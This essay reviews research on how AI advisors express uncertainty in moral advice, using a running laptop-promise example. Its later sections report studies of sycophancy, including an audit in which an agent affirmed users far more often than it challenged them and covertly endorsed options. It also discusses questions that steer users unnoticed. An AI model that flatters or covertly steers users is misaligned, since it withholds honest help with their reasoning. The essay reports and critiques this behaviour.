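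The top performers' advice helped no more than anyone else's. But the people who received it believed it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their advisors had played. The best players had written more advice, and readers apparently mistook quantity for quality. The Psychologist notes that the longer advice might have helped more if people had had more time to absorb it, which the studies didn't test.

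Some hedges make a reply longer, such as a caveat that adds a sentence or a list of perspectives that adds several. If users rate such replies as more helpful than a flat recommendation, they may just be responding to the length, much as people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers with long explanations. Researchers would need to compare replies of equal length to rule this out.

Familiarity can affect ratings too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A company that compares a new chatbot that hedges with one its users have known for months could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for a dislike of hedging.

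### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

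Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had evidently picked up some suggestions too. Even when the advice was about something consequential, more than 60% reported following it. Yet the advice briefly lowered people's well-being, and in the long run they were no better or worse off than the control group.

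So people can act on advice without any measurable improvement in their well-being, even if the advice was good. An evening spent thinking about a failing relationship will leave most people in a worse mood than an evening of gardening, and one short conversation was unlikely to change someone's general well-being weeks later.

Well-being is also a doubtful measure of moral advice in particular. Someone who apologises to a sister after ten years of silence may feel dreadful for a week and still have done the right thing. Advice that led the seller to keep the promise may have been excellent even though it left them $100 poorer.

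### What users know about their own needs

Ratings still have some value, because users know whether a reply answered their question, told them anything new and made sense to them. A seller who learns nothing from two lists of considerations is right to rate them lower.

People can also distinguish fairly well between kinds of help when researchers ask about each one separately, rather than asking a single question about helpfulness. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic one much higher for making them feel recognised (0.73 standard deviations) and for emotional support (0.54), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

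The people who chose the sycophantic AI seem to have wanted comfort while still knowing what good reasoning looks like. When 500 participants tried three AIs and picked one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

A low rating may also be a warning that a hedge has done harm. Suppose the uncle needs a laptop by tomorrow and will buy one elsewhere if he hears nothing tonight. The seller asks a chatbot, gets a careful "it depends", and is still undecided at midnight, so the promise is broken without the seller ever choosing to break it. When the decision is more serious, such as whether to report a colleague who is mistreating a patient, every day of indecision could hurt someone. Ibrahim and colleagues list certainty,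 meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, among the kinds of support people seek from advice, and sometimes people have good reason to seek it.

It is also somewhat patronising to decide that users should want moral understanding when they have asked for a recommendation, since not everyone who asks for advice wants to become a better moral reasoner at that moment.

Users usually rate a reply straight after reading it, before they know how things will turn out and without seeing what another reply would have said. The advice also affects people who never rate it, such as the uncle or the friend who is waiting for an apology. However well users know their own needs, their ratings will miss benefits and harms to other people unless the users happen to care about those people.

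### Tests that could find a hidden benefit

To test understanding, researchers could ask people about a changed version of the case a week later. Suppose the uncle has already bought another laptop, or the "promise" was only a remark about what the laptop might be worth. Someone who grasped why the promise mattered should see that these changes weaken it, while someone who memorised "keep your promise" may not. Seeing this is close to what Hills means by drawing moral conclusions, and testing for it would be fairer than an essay to people who understand more than they can explain. The test also avoids part of the problem of having no answer key, because people who disagree about the original case can still agree that it matters whether the uncle wants the laptop.

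To measure confidence, the researchers could ask people how sure they are about easy and hard cases before and after reading advice. A useful hedge would make people less sure about cases where the reasons are closely balanced, but no less sure about easy cases like the drowning child. A hedge that made them less sure about everything would only unsettle them.

Researchers could test whether hedges make people read more critically by planting mistakes in the advice. After the last of their five sessions, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household item. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and the researchers checked whether participants accepted them. In moral advice, the mistake could be a false statement about the case, such as that the uncle already owns a good laptop, or a reason that doesn't support the recommendation. If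 hedges make people think, readers of hedged advice should catch more of these mistakes without rejecting more of the sound reasons.

Conduct is harder to measure. The messages that Cheng and colleagues collected are a good start, because writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box to say one should. Researchers could follow up a few weeks later to find out whether people sent an apology and, with everyone's consent, ask the other person involved whether things had improved.

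Researchers could also ask the user to rate the advice again after the uncle has reacted and the user has read the best case for the opposite choice. A reply that merely felt good should lose some of its appeal by then. A hedge that was irritating at first might look better, or it might still seem like a waste of time.

These tests could give conflicting results for the same hedge. It might make people better at handling new cases but lead more of them to break promises they should have kept. Hills and her critics would weigh those results differently, so researchers should report them separately instead of combining them into one score. The tests are also slow and expensive, while a rating takes a second, so developers will probably keep relying on ratings for most of their training. But they could run the tests on a few hundred users and check whether the ratings predict the results. Where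 they do, ratings would be good enough.

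## Ways of expressing uncertainty that aim to help users reason

If an AI advisor says only "I'm not sure", the laptop seller has a reason to think again but doesn't know what to reconsider. Some researchers want AI advisors to use uncertainty to prompt users to reason, for instance by asking about something the user has overlooked. Their work so far consists largely of arguments, prototypes and simulations.

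### Pointing instead of telling

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare two ways of letting a friend know that it's raining. You can tell the friend, who then takes your word for it, or you can point at the window so that the friend sees the rain. They call an AI that issues moral directives an "authority machine". They would prefer an "inspiration machine", which draws the user's attention to something and lets the user reach the conclusion.

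Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry mainly about moral deskilling, which they present as a risk and not as something anyone has observed. People who always navigate by GPS get worse at finding their way, and people who always ask an AI what to do might likewise get worse at moral judgment. If they lost access to the AI, they would also be no better off than before they used it.

An inspiration machine doesn't have to be sincere or expert, which is an important advantage for chatbots. In one of their examples, a colleague makes his usual joke that a biologist messed up the statistics in her new paper, and she thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. A chatbot's question could similarly remind the seller that the uncle has stopped looking for a laptop, even if nothing in the model corresponds to doubt. So it matters less what a model's "I'm not sure" reflects, if anything.

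The biologist would have had a better reason to check if the remark had come from a trained statistician. An inspiration machine therefore needs enough credibility for people to consider its questions, but not so much that they defer to it. Hedging could reduce deference but also credibility, since Landes, Voinea and Uszkai expect users to dismiss an AI that seems to be guessing.

Among existing proposals, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favor the Socratic assistant of Lara and Deckers (2020), which questions users instead of telling them what to do. They contrast it with a design by Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in which users rank their values and the AI recommends whatever fits the ranking. A seller who ranked loyalty above money would get advice to keep the promise, and would never have to consider how far loyalty goes. A Socratic assistant might ask the seller how far loyalty goes, or whether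 they would feel the same about a promise to a stranger.

A question can also imply a verdict, as in their example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" A flat assertion can make people think if they treat it as a claim to test. A developer can't turn an authority machine into an inspiration machine just by phrasing its replies as questions, because the difference lies partly in how the user takes the reply.

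### Doubt that a percentage leaves out

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic from hermeneutic uncertainty in professional work. Uncertainty is epistemic when more information could in principle remove it. For example, an AI can sensibly tell a doctor that a bacterial infection is 70% likely. Uncertainty is hermeneutic when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. A doctor whose patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse may be unsure how to interpret the pattern of visits, whether to ask about abuse directly, and what to write in the records.

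They treat ethical uncertainty as part of hermeneutic uncertainty, and trace it to human values being unfinished. This isn't quite the same as moral uncertainty, which a moral realist can have about a question with a fixed answer. If human values are unfinished, there may not yet be a fixed answer.

They say a number focuses users on one variable, while other expressions of doubt can broaden their attention. The AI might tell the doctor that the pattern "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and suggest giving the patient more time to talk. They also propose a "contestability indicator" for teachers, which would show which comments on a student's essay involve disputed cultural interpretations and which concern technical faults in the writing. A similar indicator could work for moral advice. It could mark "your uncle may be counting on this laptop" as something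 to find out and "a promise outweighs $100" as something people dispute, so the seller would know what the doubt was about.

However, the suggested wording for the doctor doesn't indicate how likely abuse is. "Warrants attention" could be based on a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently to each. Whether someone is abusing the patient is a matter of fact, even if the right response isn't. Delacroix and colleagues accept numbers for some clinical questions, so the best policy may be to give a numerical estimate for the facts, where the AI has a decent one, and use words for the parts that people dispute.

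They also want professional communities to develop the wording together. For suspected abuse, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates could agree on when and how an AI should raise a concern. It's harder to see who would do this for family promises, because they don't fall under any profession.

### Three strategies and a simulated user

*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Delacroix and two of her co-authors also worked on, is the most direct test of such designs. It compared three strategies that an artificial moral advisor could use to help people "stay with the uncertainty". The examples below illustrate the strategies with the laptop case and don't come from the study.

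| Strategy | What such an advisor might say |
|---|---|
| Perspective-multiplying | "How would this look to your uncle, or to someone who needs the laptop more than he does?" |
| Tension-preserving | "Your word matters here and so does the money. Choosing one won't make the other stop mattering." |
| Process-reflecting | "You've mentioned the $100 three times. What makes it hard to let go of?" |

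They compared these with a baseline advisor, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. The users were language models too. Each simulated user received a persona, discussed an ethical dilemma with one of the advisors, and filled in questionnaires before and after. Each persona was either a declarative description of a person or a narrative about them.

All six advisors produced distinguishable patterns of conversation. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much the simulated users revised their views. The lack of difference in revision isn't necessarily a failure, since understanding can improve while the verdict stays the same. But the results suggest that having users rate their views on a slider before and after the advice, as several experiments on AI moral advice do, would miss much of the difference between these strategies.

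The finding that the advisors behaved differently should carry over fairly well to real conversations, because it concerns what the advisors do. Simulation also lets researchers send the same persona to all six advisors with no memory of the others, which is impossible with people. Because it takes few resources, it is useful for discarding strategies that advisors never carry out as intended.

The study by Greco and colleagues provides only limited evidence about effects on users, because models played the users and no single model was best at it. People are divided over hard dilemmas. Open models imitated this division by having different personas take different sides, while closed models tended to make each persona hedge. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, five simulated users at 0 and five at 10 have the same average as ten at 5, but an advisor that aims to unsettle firm opinions has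 many to unsettle in the first group and almost none in the second. Declarative personas better captured the diversity of people's starting views, while narrative personas changed their minds more realistically.

A simulated seller also has no real uncle and doesn't get bored, whereas real users can leave the conversation. If a fifth of them left after each of three questions, only about half would reach the end (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and those who remained would probably appear highly engaged. Only tests with people could show whether users learned anything from the questions.

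### Tiring, evasive or leading questions

Someone who asks a chatbot at two in the morning whether to leave a sick partner may be too tired to reason through the question at length. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that moral reflection is draining, and that facing one's own inconsistencies can be "uncomfortable or even infuriating". They reply that an examined life can be more fulfilling, but that won't be much comfort to a user who is already exhausted.

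A better reply is that people in distress may not be looking for a verdict either. According to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, people who seek moral advice often want "intimacy more than instruction". Neither a firm recommendation nor a list of questions would meet that need. It seems reasonable for the advisor to ask at most one question, and to make a recommendation if the person wants one or has to act soon. So the objection only limits when to use a Socratic assistant.

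Critics could also say that an advisor that only asks questions avoids responsibility because it can never be wrong, which benefits the company that runs it. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous social situations, partly answers this criticism. It recommends separating what the user reported from what the model inferred, presenting several plausible interpretations before ranking them, and avoiding advice that depends on one unverified interpretation.

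If a user's friend hasn't replied to a message for a week, a chatbot could admit that it doesn't know why and still suggest a short, kind message that would be suitable whether the friend is angry, ill or busy. This is definite advice, and the user can blame the chatbot if it's bad. The approach works less well for moral doubt, because sometimes every option is wrong on one of the competing views. The chatbot then has to say which way it leans or decline to say, and declining can be evasive.

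The objection that questions can steer people is harder to answer, partly because there is evidence for it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports an audit of an AI agent that helped people reflect on decisions in a randomized trial. The agent was instructed not to "automatically validate everything the user says". Yet in 30% of its turns, the most common kind, it restated what the person had said, validated it and asked an open question. After people took a position, the agent affirmed 42 times more often than it challenged. In 45% of the turns where it asked them to settle on an option, it also endorsed one.

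According to the audit, this is not sycophancy in the strict sense of agreeing with any position regardless of its merits. The amount of praise did vary, from 24% of turns for one participant to 73% for another. But a person whose views get so little challenge gets little help examining them, and may leave believing they reached the conclusion entirely on their own.

Better engagement could even strengthen the steering. Lyu and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning from a language model may make it more persuasive by leading people to reflect more deeply. If so, we can't assume that the engagement Greco and colleagues observed is purely beneficial.

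Every advisor steers, and a direct recommendation such as "sell it to your uncle" steers the most, as defenders of Socratic designs can point out. But users can see a recommendation and reject it, whereas they may not notice how questions steer them. Socratic designs could make their influence easier to see by stating the AI's leaning before the questions, or by including a question that counts against that leaning.

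A separate analysis of the conversation might also help users reason. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, which takes users through a structured disagreement and then passes the transcript to other language models. These models identify where the two sides agree and disagree, and where they might agree on points nobody discussed. They also assess how strongly concerns such as harm and fairness featured, and provide supporting passages that users can check.

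CONSIDER also assesses the user's "epistemic humility", meaning how far they acknowledged uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. This is riskier, because someone who is rightly certain that torturing dogs is wrong could seem arrogant, and other users might learn to add hedges they don't mean.

### Grading the reasoning in a reply

Trials with people are slow, so developers may want to grade the advice itself. For *MOREBENCH*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria per dilemma and 23,018 in total. The criteria fall under five headings: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations trade off, supporting a helpful outcome, and avoiding harmful or illegal advice. A "helpful" outcome clarifies what the person could do and what would follow.

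Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A reply that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one should score 100, and one that does the reverse should score 0. An invented rubric for the laptop might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that the uncle may be relying on the promise | +3 |
| Explains how the promise weighs against the $100 | +2 |
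| Sets out what the seller could do next | +2 |
| Claims without evidence that the uncle won't mind | −3 |

The weights add up to 10, ignoring signs. A reply that does the first two things, avoids the false reassurance and then stops would earn 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points, or 80 out of 100, without helping the seller decide what to do next. The real rubrics could also give high scores to replies that don't commit to an answer, because only 16% of their criteria concern helpful outcomes, compared with 39% for identifying considerations.

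The rubrics don't seem to favor particular verdicts. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). A language model does the marking, and its judgments match human experts' reasonably well.

Chiu and colleagues' main results are for thinking traces, which are the reasoning a model produces before its answer or, for some commercial models, a summary of that reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's traces satisfied 32% of the helpfulness criteria, while GPT-5-mini's satisfied 71%. The researchers noticed that Claude's traces often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. However, a model can reason abstractly and then give the user concrete advice. After a correction for length, the scores for models' traces and final answers had a correlation of 0.47, which was not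 statistically significant, so the trace scores are weak evidence about the advice people saw.

The scores also had no obvious relationship with rankings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers. People there ask about many topics and vote on answers rather than thinking traces, so this doesn't show that users are indifferent to good moral reasoning.

For these designs, the bigger problem is that the rubrics grade the advisor's reasoning rather than the user's. A Socratic reply would lose marks for not explaining the trade-off between the promise and the money, even though it is meant to let the seller weigh them. A chatbot trained to maximize these scores might become very good at doing users' moral reasoning for them.

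### Options outside the dilemma

Sometimes people are torn because they have noticed only two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two more to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that preserved a core aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict, for example by considering someone the original options ignored or by changing the time frame. In the laptop case, a compromise would be to ask the uncle for $250. A reframed option would be to tell him about the online price and let him decide whether to hold the seller to the promise.

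People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time, and the compromise was the more popular of the two. Dilemmas about safety and security were an exception when the choice was a person's own rather than an AI's, presumably because people are less willing to compromise when someone could be seriously harmed.

Language models seem to be good at writing such options. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5's reframed options won 68% of the time overall, and those written by people won 24%. On feasibility alone, the two were almost level (44% and 43%). Nobody tried to carry the options out, so a chatbot's most appealing suggestion may not work.

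The results are also a reason to be cautious about simulated users. People chose the new options about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them (60% and 62%), but the 15 language models chose the human-written ones 41% of the time and GPT-5's 82% of the time. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, a language model playing the user could accept an AI advisor's suggestions much more often than a person would.

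A third option, such as asking the uncle, can make it less important to resolve the moral doubt. If promises bind strictly, he can release the seller from this one, and if consequences are what matter, he knows best how much he would mind. Choi and colleagues warn against treating such options as universally correct. In this case, the uncle may say "of course, sell it" only to be polite.

### Two designs for the laptop seller

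The plain reply for comparison tells the seller to keep the promise, with one reservation about needing the money for something urgent, like rent. A Socratic assistant might instead reply:

> What has your uncle done since you agreed on $200? If he had promised you a laptop and then got a better offer, what would you want him to do?

The first question could lead the seller to realize that the uncle has stopped looking and to see why that matters. But the seller still has no answer, and may already have thought about all this. The second question also favors the uncle. "What would the extra $100 let you do?" would be just as fair, and would favor selling online. The plain reply also takes a side, but it does so openly.

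Another design separates what the chatbot knows from what it doesn't, and adds a third option:

> You've told me about the promise and the two prices, but I don't know whether your uncle is counting on the laptop. If he is, I'd keep the promise. If you can't tell, you could mention the online price and ask what he'd prefer, though he may feel he has to let you off.

This reply gives the seller a fact to find out, a recommendation that depends on it and something to do in the meantime. It prompts less reasoning than the Socratic reply because it tells the seller what the decision depends on. It takes longer to read than the plain reply, and it puts part of the burden of the decision on the uncle, who thought the matter was settled.

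Much of its advantage comes from mentioning the uncle's situation, which the plain reply could do just as easily: "Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. I'd think again if he has already found another one." The seller presumably knows whether the rent is due, but may not have wondered whether the uncle still needs the laptop. The revised reply is still short and still makes a recommendation, and it points to a fact that affects how much the promise matters. It doesn't make the seller work out why the fact matters, so a seller who wants to learn that may be better off with the questions.
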